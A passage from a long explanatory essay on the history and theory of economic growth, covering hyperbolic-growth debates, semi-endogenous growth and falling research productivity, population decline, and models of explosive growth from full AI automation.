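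Economic historians more often describe a single transition. In unified growth theory, developed by Oded Galor of Brown University, population and technology slowly reinforced each other for thousands of years while incomes stayed near subsistence. Eventually technology changed fast enough to make education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and educated them more, and income per person began its sustained rise. The theory includes Kremer's feedback between people and ideas, but it predicts a lasting new state of growth rather than growth that accelerates toward infinity.

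Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution depend more on circumstance. Robert Allen emphasises that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so labour-saving machines were worth inventing there first, and they then spread. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from the rise in growth around 1800 about the probability of another.

Nielsen (2017) argues that the data behind unified growth theory are hyperbolic and contradict it. He plots 1/P against time, which gives a straight line if growth is hyperbolic, as the equation for 1/P above shows. A straight line would show that population grew hyperbolically but not why, and Galor's mechanism also makes population growth accelerate before the transition. The test also depends on the same doubtful early figures.

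Studies disagree about the pattern of early population growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), using 206 estimates, finds faster than exponential growth from 10,000 to 5500 BCE, then exponential growth until 1700 BCE. It also finds that growth accelerated from 1500 to 700 BCE and from 1680 to 1966, and was steady from 1100 to 1680. A single curve is hard to fit to this pattern, though noisy data would produce some apparent stops and starts even if growth had followed one.

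### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is the fullest criticism of the single curve. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what he believes is one speculative paragraph in an older book. Even in the 1970s, he notes, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When he let the growth rate vary with population raised to a power b, using data up to 1700, b came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. Exponential growth corresponds to b = 0, so the preindustrial data do not rule it out. Archaeologists can also infer ancient populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and these series mostly show separate surges in different regions. He concludes that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as the single curve does.

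Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in reply that the figures for the year 1 could be wrong by enough to erase the trend. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the earlier growth would be 100-fold, which is not absurd. He thinks discarding this period removes one piece of evidence for the curve without helping its rivals much, because growth still accelerated over the longest spans and again after 1500, where the data are better. He also thinks a curve with few adjustable numbers deserves more initial credence than several exponentials joined together.

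Garfinkel answered that the centuries after 1500 cannot settle the question, because both sides expect growth to rise then. Population also grew in that period for an unrelated reason, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas in Europe, Asia and Africa. He finds it more natural to think that hunting, farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farmers, unlike wandering bands, could clear land and accumulate draft animals, and only industrial societies organise scientific research. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump in growth less likely, unless something made them all change together.

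Roodman replied, in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, that the critique mostly tested b = 1, Kremer's exact proportionality, when any b above zero is enough for growth to accelerate. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power b, then output raised to the power −b falls in a straight line and hits zero at a finite date, just as 1/P does. Roodman estimates b at about 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, but that estimate includes the industrial centuries, and Garfinkel asked whether the pattern existed before them. Roodman also granted that growth may have sped up in episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which relies on the accelerating pattern for its own argument about this century, calls the data a reasonable "though ambiguous" fit.

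The data before 1500 are too poor to show whether growth was hyperbolic. Evidence from the isolated regions makes it likely that larger populations invented more. It is still unclear how much of the acceleration this explains, compared with land, crops, institutions and energy.

### Why the acceleration stopped

The acceleration has ended, at least for now, whatever caused it. Kremer's explanation starts from a limit that his simple model ignores. Families can grow only so fast, so population cannot adjust instantly to every improvement in technology. As technology improved faster, production began to grow faster than population, and income per person rose instead of falling back to subsistence. Kremer puts the growth of income per person at 0.5% a year early in the nineteenth century and 2% by its end.

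For most of history a richer population grew faster, since more children were born and survived. Above a certain income this relationship reversed, a change known as the demographic transition. Economists have proposed that parents had fewer children because higher wages meant giving up more income to raise them, particularly when women's pay rose relative to men's. They have also suggested that schooling made each child more expensive and that parents came to depend less on their children for support. Davidson dates the change to around 1880. Poorer countries went through it later, which is why world population growth kept rising until the late 1960s.

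After the demographic transition, more output no longer led to more people, and so no longer added potential inventors. New ideas still raised output, but this mainly raised income per person. The model's equation tying population (P) to technology (A) no longer holds. If population then grows at a constant rate, it does not become infinite at any finite date.

The transition does not by itself explain why growth per person settled at 2%. In Kremer's simplest equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. World population has risen fivefold since 1900, so growth at the frontier should have risen from about 2% a year to 10%, but it has not. Kremer points to a version of the equation by Charles Jones, in which a given improvement in technology takes more effort as technology advances. With that change, a population that grows at a constant rate produces steady growth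 in technology, and the equation still produces the acceleration in the older record as long as population rises with output.

### What the record implies for the future

The long record shows that growth can change a great deal, so its steadiness over the past 150 years does not prove that it will stay steady. The world growth rate has risen roughly a hundredfold since 5000 BCE, and a historian in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous millennium would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The record is much less useful for predicting when growth might speed up again. Roodman's projection of infinite output in 2047 assumes that the process behind past acceleration is still running, but the central link in that process broke in the late nineteenth century. Roodman does not expect infinite output, and takes the projection as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike or collapse.

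Even if growth has come in jumps, another is possible. Garfinkel, who rejects the curve, thinks that someone convinced of two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, although this doesn't indicate when it would happen. In each of Hanson's growth modes, the economy doubled some 150 to 250 times as fast as in the one before, so if the pattern held, the next mode would have a doubling time of days or weeks. This estimate rests on only two ratios, and the next mode could be far off, since the farming era alone lasted thousands of years.

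Growth probably accelerated while extra output could create extra inventors, and it stopped accelerating once that was no longer true. This claim has better support than any particular date for the change. Davidson argues that AI able to do research could make growth explosive by restoring the link between output and invention, since output can buy computers. Machines have never done the inventing before, so history cannot show how strong that link would be. Growth also did not accelerate in every century. In Kremer's figures, world population did not grow from 200 to 400 CE, and its growth did not regain the pace of the first millennium BCE until about 1000.

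## Ideas, researchers and population as the source of lasting growth

Income per person in the frontier economies kept rising after the demographic transition, although richer families no longer had more children. Economists attribute this lasting growth mainly to new ideas. Countries with more factories and machines are richer, but the growth that comes from saving to build them fades.

### Diminishing returns to capital

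Robert Solow and Trevor Swan showed why in separate papers in 1956. Their model can use the production formula from the first section, Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.4. Suppose technology (A) stays at 1 and the number of workers stays constant. Output per worker is then k^0.4, where k is capital per worker. Suppose also that each year the country invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Invested | Worn out | Growth of output that year |
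|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.0% |
| 10.1 | 2.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

With one unit of capital per worker, the country invests four times as much as it loses to wear and tear. As capital accumulates, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because the same number of workers must run them all, but wear and tear rises in proportion to the stock. At about ten units, all investment goes on replacing worn-out machines and growth stops.

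A higher saving rate only raises the level at which output stops growing. If this country doubles its investment to 40% of output, output grows 2% in the first year and more slowly after that. Output ends 59% higher, at 4.0 per worker. This is a level effect, and no country can repeat it indefinitely, because investment cannot exceed output.

Growth continues only if A rises. Better technology makes more machines worth buying, so in the long run capital grows as fast as output. Output per worker then grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by 0.6, so TFP growth of 1.2% a year sustains growth of 2%. Solow assumed that technology improves at some rate, without explaining where the improvement comes from.

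### Non-rival ideas

Most economists now start from the explanation of lasting growth that Paul Romer gave in a 1990 paper. He pointed out that ideas are non-rival, meaning one person's use of an idea does not reduce anyone else's. A lorry can carry only one load at a time, but any number of factories can build lorries from the same design.

A firm that wants to double its output can build a second identical factory and hire a second workforce, but it does not have to invent its product again. In Roodman's illustration, doubling labour and capital is therefore enough to double output, and improving technology as well raises output further. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

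Non-rival ideas also change how population affects living standards. If a hundred people share one lorry, each has a hundredth of it, and less as more people arrive, but any number of people can use the whole formula for a drug. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Kremer's model of the distant past relies on this property of inventions.

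Because ideas are non-rival, an inventor pays for a discovery once and competitors can then copy it cheaply. Competition would push the price down to the cost of making copies and leave the inventor with a loss. Romer's model therefore gives inventors some power to charge more than that, as a patent does.

### The idea production function

The idea production function describes how much new technology a given research effort yields:

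dA/dt = q × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, for example the number of scientists and engineers, and q measures how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1. It is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many find less than twice as much. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects new discovery. It is positive if past ideas help researchers find more, and negative if the easiest ideas went first. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

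g = q × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Romer's model sets φ to 1. The denominator then equals 1, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever, and more researchers produce faster growth. In 1995 Charles Jones objected that growth had not risen even though the number of researchers had risen enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If λ and φ were both 1, growth of 2% in the 1930s would have risen to 46%.

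Jones's alternative is to let φ be less than 1. Technology then holds back its own growth rate, because A^(1−φ) rises as A does. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = λn / (1−φ)

The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that technology grows at a constant rate only if research effort keeps growing. The formula for the long-run growth rate does not include the productivity term q, so better laboratories or a larger science budget raise the level of technology without changing that rate.

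In Jones's model, growth would slow if the number of researchers stopped rising, even when each discovery helps with the next, as it does if φ is 0.5. In this literature, "ideas are getting harder to find" means that φ is below 1, so the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain than before.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reports that the evidence collected with Bloom implies a φ of about −2 if λ is 1, or about −1 if λ is 0.75. With the first pair of values, technology grows in the long run at a third of the rate at which research effort grows, and each doubling of technology means the next percentage gain takes eight times as much research effort. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year, which implies TFP growth of 1.4% a year. This agrees with actual TFP growth, but it is not an independent test, because Bloom and colleagues estimated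 φ from the same history.

The same values imply that if the number of researchers stopped growing, TFP growth would fall from 1.5% a year to half that within 22 years and to about 0.3% after a century. A single permanent doubling of research effort would double the growth rate at first, but this boost to growth would fade, leaving technology about 26% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The twentyfold rise in science spending that Aschenbrenner imagines would eventually make technology about 2.7 times as advanced.

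### Evidence from chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of, for example, TFP or crop yields by the number of effective researchers, which they calculate as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. They find that research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, because the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold while TFP growth slowed.

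A fall in research productivity across the whole economy would not by itself disprove Romer's conclusion. Economists who wanted to keep that conclusion had suggested that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. Research on each product could then be as productive as ever, even though it takes more researchers to keep the whole economy growing. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual products and firms.

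| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | −5% | 14 years |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −7% | 10 years |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −10% | 7 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |
| Listed US firms | three decades | about −10% | 7 years |

Computer chips are the clearest case of falling research productivity. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. American corn yields have risen at a fairly steady rate while research on seeds has grown more than twentyfold. If research on pests and weeds is also counted, research effort has grown several-fold, and the decline in productivity is smaller but still clear.

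Bloom and colleagues measure the output of medical research by the number of new drugs approved and by years of life saved. Research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold from 1970 to 2015. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. For cancer and heart disease, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

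The results for firms are the noisiest because they rely on growth in a company's sales, employment or market value as a measure of ideas, and all of these depend on many other things. But firms can move into new products, so these results are the most relevant to the suggestion that growth comes from spreading research more widely.

The rate at which research productivity falls is a poor guide to how hard a field has become. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so by that measure chips were highly responsive to research. If TFP responded to research as chip density has, research growth of 4.3% a year would yield TFP growth above 20%. Research productivity in chips fell fast because engineers made so many percentage gains, each a little harder than the last.

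### Challenges to the evidence

Much of the criticism of Bloom and colleagues concerns whether their measure of research productivity is appropriate, since they expect constant effort to produce constant percentage gains. The OECD describes the dispute this way, and a short comment in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* likewise questions that benchmark. If researchers added the same number of transistors every year, their percentage gains would shrink, but it would be odd to call them less productive.

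This objection changes the conclusion in some fields but not others. Chip researchers have become vastly more productive if their output is counted in transistors added. Corn research has become less productive even in absolute terms, because American yields have grown by roughly two bushels an acre each year for decades while the research effort multiplied. TFP is closer to corn, since its yearly absolute gains are perhaps twice those of the 1930s, against a 23-fold increase in effort. Percentages are the right measure for the argument about living standards anyway, because growth of 2% a year is itself a percentage.

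TFP is a more serious weakness because economists calculate it as a remainder, so it also reflects regulation, poor management and the shift of spending towards services. If any of these slowed TFP growth, it would look like a fall in research productivity. Early figures for research effort are also probably too low, because many inventors in the 1930s worked outside corporate laboratories and did not appear in research budgets. Effort has therefore probably risen by less than the recorded 23-fold, but the error would have to account for almost the entire increase to bring φ up to 1.

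According to Nintil, a blog about science and economics, Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and also found that research productivity was falling.

Teresa Fort and colleagues made a more direct challenge in 2025 in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to American firms over 46 years and separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine, from researchers to ideas and from ideas to growth. Patents per researcher had risen, and the relationship between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable. Firms had lost the part of their growth that was unrelated to patenting. If that is correct, the estimate of φ attributes to research a slowdown that had other causes, and additional researchers contribute more to growth than it implies. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since changes in law and corporate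 strategy can increase their number without more invention. But Fort and colleagues also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, so this objection does not overturn their result.

In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) model an economy that funds research out of its output and ask what happens if φ is very low. A larger stock of knowledge makes discovery harder, but it also raises output and so the research budget. If the first effect is strong enough, the economy can alternate between bursts of innovation and lulls, because some knowledge becomes obsolete during a lull, which makes discovery easier again. They treat this as a stress test of the theory and do not claim to have found such cycles in data. When growth in the model is steady, its long-run rate still depends on population growth.

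### What happens if population falls

Research effort can grow faster than population for a long time as a country moves more of its people into research, but not forever. If 1% of workers do research and that share grows 3.3% a year, roughly the rate that raised growth in research effort to 4.3% when population grew 1%, everyone would be a researcher after about 140 years. Schooling can't keep rising forever either. In the very long run n, the growth rate of research effort, falls to the rate of population growth, unless something other than people can do research. With population growth of 1% and φ at −2, technology would grow by only a third of a percent a year.

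Growth models had typically assumed that population would grow or hold steady, as Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In his 2022 paper he asked what they imply if it shrinks. He assumes that output equals technology times the number of people, with everyone contributing to new ideas as they work, and that population falls at a constant rate η (eta). Technology then approaches a ceiling. In the semi-endogenous version, the ceiling relative to today's level is:

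(1 + (1−φ) × g / (λη))^(1/(1−φ))

where g is today's growth rate. If technology grows 1% a year now and population falls 1% a year, φ of −2 and λ of 1 give the cube root of 4, which is 1.6. The table shows the ceiling on income per person, as a multiple of today's, for different values.

| Population decline per year | φ = 1 (Romer) | φ = −1, λ = 0.75 | φ = −2, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
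| 1% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

If population keeps shrinking, living standards gradually stop rising, even with Romer's φ of 1. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. When population falls by 0.5% a year, living standards take about 85 to 250 years to make half of their remaining gain, depending on φ and λ.

Jones calls the alternative the Expanding Cosmos, in which population and income per person both grow without end. He adds parents who choose how many children to have. Parents do not take into account that their children may have ideas that benefit everybody, so they have fewer children than would be best for the family line as a whole. In his calibration, population falls 0.5% a year when parents choose for themselves. In the best outcome, population grows 1.16% a year and income per person grows 0.43%. That income growth is well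 below the historical 2% because the calculation leaves out temporary sources of growth such as rising education.

Delay can rule out the better outcome. As population falls and knowledge accumulates, one more person's ideas add less and less to the existing stock. Once technology growth drops below about 0.1% a year, the value of those ideas no longer justifies the extra children, and even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. In Jones's model, reaching that point takes about 240 years if technology growth starts at 1% a year and population falls by 0.5% a year. In the better outcome, people would eventually spend 46% of their time having and raising children, compared with one-eighth when they choose for themselves.

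His population figures came from the United Nations' 2019 projections, which put fertility at 1.8 births per woman in the United States and 1.7 in China, below the slightly more than two needed for a stable population. In its 2024 projections, the UN lowered these figures to about 1.6 and 1.0. It put the world average at 2.25 and expected it to fall to 1.8 by 2100, with population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If fertility then stayed at 1.8, each generation would be about 14% smaller than the last, a decline of roughly 0.5% a year. That matches Jones's calibration, but the decline would begin some 60 years from now, and until then the world would have more potential researchers than it has today.

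### The case for a slowdown and the replies

The argument that growth will slow without a new source of research effort depends on φ being below 1 and on people continuing to do the research. Every past boost to research effort other than population growth has a limit, and even China and India can enter research only once. Jones shares Gordon's pessimistic conclusion about the twenty-first century, but for a different reason, since he does not think the great inventions are over.

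Economists who prefer Romer's φ of 1 think growth can hold steady with a constant number of researchers. The choice of φ matters a great deal if population levels off, because growth then continues at a steady rate with φ at 1, but continues at a slowing rate with φ below 1. It matters less if population shrinks, because both versions then end in stagnation, though at very different incomes.

Other replies question whether the population will keep declining. Feyrer, Sacerdote and Stern suggest that birth rates may recover as the status of women improves. Groups with many children may also become a larger share of the population. Jones cites Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has had more than seven births per woman in recent decades. A group that makes up 1% of a population and grows 3% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5%, becomes the majority in about 130 years if its children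 keep its habits. The Empty Planet would take longer than that to develop, so a projection of steady decline over several centuries is fragile. Jones agrees that this possibility is important and presents his paper as a study of what would follow from decline, not a forecast of it.

Jones is less convinced that machines or schooling could make up for missing people. If the number of workers falls while their machines remain, each worker has more equipment. One model turns this into permanent growth by assuming that machines never wear out. But capital loses 3 to 5% of its value a year, or more, while populations shrink by 1% at most, so capital per worker would not keep rising. Better education could replace lost researchers only if the same 16 years of schooling made each generation more capable than the last, forever. He finds no sign of that in data on individual earnings.

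His model also contains no machines that do research. If AI systems could do research, firms could build up research effort by spending more on computers, and n would no longer depend on how many children people have.

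## Full automation and growth from capital alone

In Solow's model, growth from saving fades because a fixed number of workers must run more and more machines. If machines could do the workers' jobs as well, saving could keep an economy growing even if nobody made another discovery. Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu both rely on this argument. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, set out the economic models behind it. The argument runs as follows:

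1. Machines will be able to do nearly all the tasks that people do at work.
2. Firms can build these machines out of ordinary output, as they build lorries and computers.
3. Labour therefore becomes an accumulable input, which an economy can increase by investing.
4. Capital never runs short of labour, so its diminishing returns disappear.
5. Growth speeds up.

Davidson illustrates the change with laptops. Extra laptops sit idle once everyone who can use one has one, but a machine that replaced both the laptop and its user would never sit idle for lack of a user.

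### Growth without workers

Suppose machines do all the work. Output is then proportional to the capital stock, which includes the machines that replace workers:

Y = B × K

B is the value of what a unit of capital makes in a year without human help. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ (delta) of the capital wears out, the capital stock changes each year by sBK − δK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, and output grows at the same rate while B stays constant:

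growth = sB − δ

K does not appear in the result, so growth no longer slows as machines accumulate. The country in the Solow example saved 20% of its output, lost 5% of its capital each year and eventually stopped growing. If machines did all its work and B were 0.4, it would grow indefinitely at 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is about as fast as world output already grows.

Growth of 30% a year requires sB to equal 0.35. If people save 20% of output, B must be 1.75, which means capital produces goods equal to its own value in about seven months. If they save half, a B of 0.7 is enough, and capital takes 17 months. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States in 2019 had about $70 trillion of capital and produced $20 trillion of output, so its capital took three and a half years to produce its own value, with 180 million people working.

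### The price of a machine worker

B depends mainly on the price, c, of a machine that can do one person's job. Erdil and Besiroglu use the production formula from the first section with slightly different exponents, 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. They put 70% of the capital stock into machine workers and the rest into buildings and equipment, the split that maximises growth. Output is then

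Y = A × (0.7K / c)^0.7 × (0.3K)^0.3

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling K doubles output. B is everything that multiplies K in the formula. With American data for 2019, B is about 1,262 / c^0.7, where c is in dollars. The growth rates below assume that 5% of all capital wears out each year.

| Price of a machine worker | B | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
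| $900,000 | 0.09 | none | none |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 1% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 0.40 | 3% | 15% |
| $45,000 | 0.70 | 9% | 30% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 25% | 70% |
| $12,000 | 1.76 | 30% | 83% |

A machine that matched a worker at every task and lasted as long as other equipment would be worth buying at any price below about $900,000. But an economy that ran on machines costing that much could not produce enough to replace its equipment as it wore out. Full automation can therefore become profitable long before it makes growth fast. Trammell and Korinek add that full automation should eventually become profitable if anyone can build such machines at any price, because wages keep rising while the price of the machines need not.

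Erdil and Besiroglu put c at $15,000. They took an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, assumed that AI software would be as efficient as the brain, and used the computing prices of the time. Ignoring wear and tear, they find that growth reaches 30% if people save 20% of output. If the machines lose about 30% of their value each year, which is more realistic for computer chips, people have to save 40% to reach the same growth. An estimate of ten times as many operations for the brain raises c to $150,000, and they agree that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at those computing prices.

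Their $15,000 also appears to be the cost of one year of computing, but the formula needs a purchase price. They spread a $30,000 chip and $30,000 of electricity over three years. By their figures, the chip could do the work of about 1.6 people, so three years of computing costs around $37,500 per worker, and B falls to 0.8. An economy that saved 20% of output and had to replace those chips every three years would not grow from capital alone. But they expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would make it sixteen times lower after a decade. If AI able to do most jobs arrives ten or twenty years after their estimate, the computing it needs could be cheap enough to outweigh the error.

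### Accelerating but slow growth

Better technology would raise B. If B rises 1% a year, output grows at 1% plus sB − δ. With B starting at 0.4, a saving rate (s) of 20% and wear (δ) of 5%, growth starts at 4%. It reaches 6.3% after 25 years, 9.2% after 50 and 17.6% after a century, and passes 30% only after about 145 years. For the first few decades, growth stays within the range of ordinary catch-up growth. If B rose 10% a year instead, growth would start at 13% and pass 30% within about 12 years.

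Growth in this model accelerates but is not hyperbolic. Trammell and Korinek expect B to rise faster than machine productivity does today. While labour is scarce, inventors profit most from making workers more productive. Once machines can do the work, inventors would profit more from making machines cheaper and better. The pace could rise further if machines also did the inventing.

### Physical work

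The $15,000 estimate covers only computing, but many jobs also require a body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2015 study that puts the price of an advanced industrial robot, of the kind used for spot welding, at about $100,000. They leave robots out of the calculation because mass production could make them much cheaper. If every machine worker needed a robot at that price, B would fall from 1.5 to 0.36, and growth at a 20% saving rate would fall from 25% to about 2%. If only one in three needed one, growth would be about 8%. A robot that ran day and night would do more than four 40-hour weeks of work each week, which would cut the robot price per worker by three-quarters. Growth would then be about 15% even if every machine worker needed a robot, though constant use would wear the robots out sooner.

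These prices matter only if robots can do the work. Trammell and Korinek note that robotics has progressed more slowly than AI for cognitive tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the difficulty of building general-purpose robots one of the better reasons to doubt fast growth. If people still had to do some tasks, those tasks could hold back total output, so automating nearly all tasks may produce much slower growth than automating all of them. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so a machine with all of them could do any job, including new kinds that appear later.

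In most of the models that Davidson and that Trammell and Korinek discuss, capital alone can drive growth without machines being perfect substitutes for workers. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only has to rise above 1. Enough machines can then replace any worker, even if each additional machine is a poorer replacement than the last. Estimates of the elasticity in today's economy are at or below 1.

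Rapid growth could also begin in the production of machines alone. Suppose robots built robots unaided while consumer goods still needed people, and capital had an exponent of 0.4 in producing those goods. Consumption would then grow 0.4 times as fast as the stock of machines, so if the stock grew 30% a year, consumption would grow 12%. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods to be exactly 1. If it is lower, the need for human labour eventually limits consumption growth. One of them examined the supply chains for robots and computers up to 2025 and found little sign that such growth had begun.

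### Returns on the first machines and later ones

The first firms to buy machine workers would recover their money fastest. In Erdil and Besiroglu's data, output per American worker is about $111,000 and labour receives 70% of it, or $78,000. A machine that cost $15,000 and did the same job would pay for itself in ten weeks. As machines multiplied, each would have less equipment to work with and bring in less income, so the payback time would lengthen to about eight months. Forecasts based on the first buyers' returns would greatly overstate the growth that follows.

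If people and machines were interchangeable, wages would fall along with the machines' earnings, to about $23,000. The economy would be far richer, but almost all the extra income would go to the owners of machines, and the labour share would fall towards zero. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation. They rise if people and machines remain imperfect substitutes, because plentiful machines then make the remaining human contribution more valuable.

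Factories also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu model this as a delay between saving and investment. In their formula, growth that would otherwise be 30% drops to 24% with an average delay of one year, and to 19% with an average delay of three. They expect the delay to be a few years and consider its effect small next to the other uncertainties. In this example, though, it pushes growth below their threshold for explosive growth.

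Chip production would limit growth at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million AI workers of human ability, fewer than the number of people employed in the United States. Their estimate leaves out the increase in chip prices that a rush to buy them would cause.

### Land

Machines can replace workers but cannot make more land. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider an economy where machines do all the work and land, a stand-in for natural resources, is fixed:

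Y = A × K^0.95 × Land^0.05

The exponent on land comes from the share of national income that goes to natural resources, which is below 5% and shows no clear rise. With land included, capital has diminishing returns again, but they are very weak. In the long run, output grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by land's share, which replaces labour's share in Solow's model. With a land share of 5%, the 1.2% TFP growth that now sustains 2% growth per person would sustain 24% growth in output. A land share of 10% would give 12%, and 20% would give 6%.

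Growth would take a long time to reach these rates. If output per unit of capital starts at 0.4, with the same 20% saving and 5% wear, growth would take about 85 years to reach even 12%. The model also assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce land. If they cannot, land's share of income would rise until output grew only as fast as people learned to use natural resources more efficiently.

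### Households' willingness to save

A constant saving rate of 20% may be too pessimistic, because machines that repay their price quickly offer a very high return. In the standard equation that Trammell and Korinek use, consumption grows at the rate

(r − ρ) / θ

where r is the return on saving, ρ (rho) measures impatience, and θ (theta) measures how much people dislike having far more to spend in some years than in others. With B at 0.4 and wear of 5%, r is 35%. If ρ is 2% and θ is 2, values that economists often use, households choose to save 54% of output, and the economy grows 16.5% a year instead of 3%. If θ is 4, they save 33% and growth is about 8%. Growth of 30% with θ at 2 requires a B of only 0.67.

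Nobody has observed how whole populations behave when returns are 35%, so these results apply the equation far beyond the evidence. People who expect to be ten times richer soon have good reason to spend now. Trammell and Korinek add that saving also depends on who receives the income. Owners of capital tend to save more than wage earners, so a shift of income towards them would raise saving. But much of the capital may belong to retired people, who spend it. Trammell and Korinek also show that if B keeps rising, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, unless people's dislike of uneven consumption increases without limit as they get richer.

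### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine counterarguments

In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all human tasks. On their scale, "unlikely" means a 10 to 33% chance and "very unlikely" means a 1 to 10% chance.

| Objection | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The gains are too tempting for every country to hold back for decades |
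| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Present use leaves a great deal of room to expand |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely | The last tasks that machines take over add the most output |
| AI does not reliably do what people intend | Unlikely | It would have to keep something like a quarter of tasks in human hands |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors in GDP show little consistent bias |
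| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | More machine workers can raise output without new ideas |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | Such preferences cover too few tasks |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physical laws limit output | Very unlikely | The economy is far from the limits |

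The ratings are judgements, and some rest on thin evidence. On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the ban, and Parliament repealed it. But the ban was meant to keep the machines from other countries while Britain used them freely at home, so it provides little evidence of what happens when a government wants less of a technology. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that restrictions have held back nuclear power, but they expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control because countries wanted them badly.

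They use a base rate to estimate whether scarce inputs would limit growth. The growth rate rose about thirtyfold between the early farming era and the point when population stopped responding to output. From this single case they estimate a 40% chance that some new obstacle would appear before the growth rate rose another tenfold. They then lower the estimate because they cannot find a specific input that seems scarce enough. But one past obstacle is consistent with almost any estimate, and the population obstacle would have been hard to identify in advance.

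The nine ratings are less favourable to explosive growth when combined than individually. If the objections were independent, using the midpoint of each range would give a 24% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Using the most favourable end of each range gives 57%, and the least favourable 9%. Erdil and Besiroglu still rate explosive growth "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33 to 66%. They argue that the objections would tend to fail together, because very capable AI that is good at removing one obstacle is probably good at removing others, and because several objections depend on the same elasticity of substitution.

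The review's introduction gives even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth happen this century. Its conclusion gives even odds of explosive growth if nearly complete automation arrives. Both estimates can hold only if such AI is almost certain to come. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review for general readers, puts the odds slightly above even.

Davidson is more cautious. He gives more than a one in three chance of explosive growth if AI can replace workers in every job, and more than a 30% chance that such AI arrives in time. Multiplying the two gives his conclusion of more than 10% for this century, although the outline of his appendices gives about 30%. He thinks a bottleneck probably wouldn't keep growth below 30% a year, because some firms already grow that fast and a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough.

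### The critique of the method

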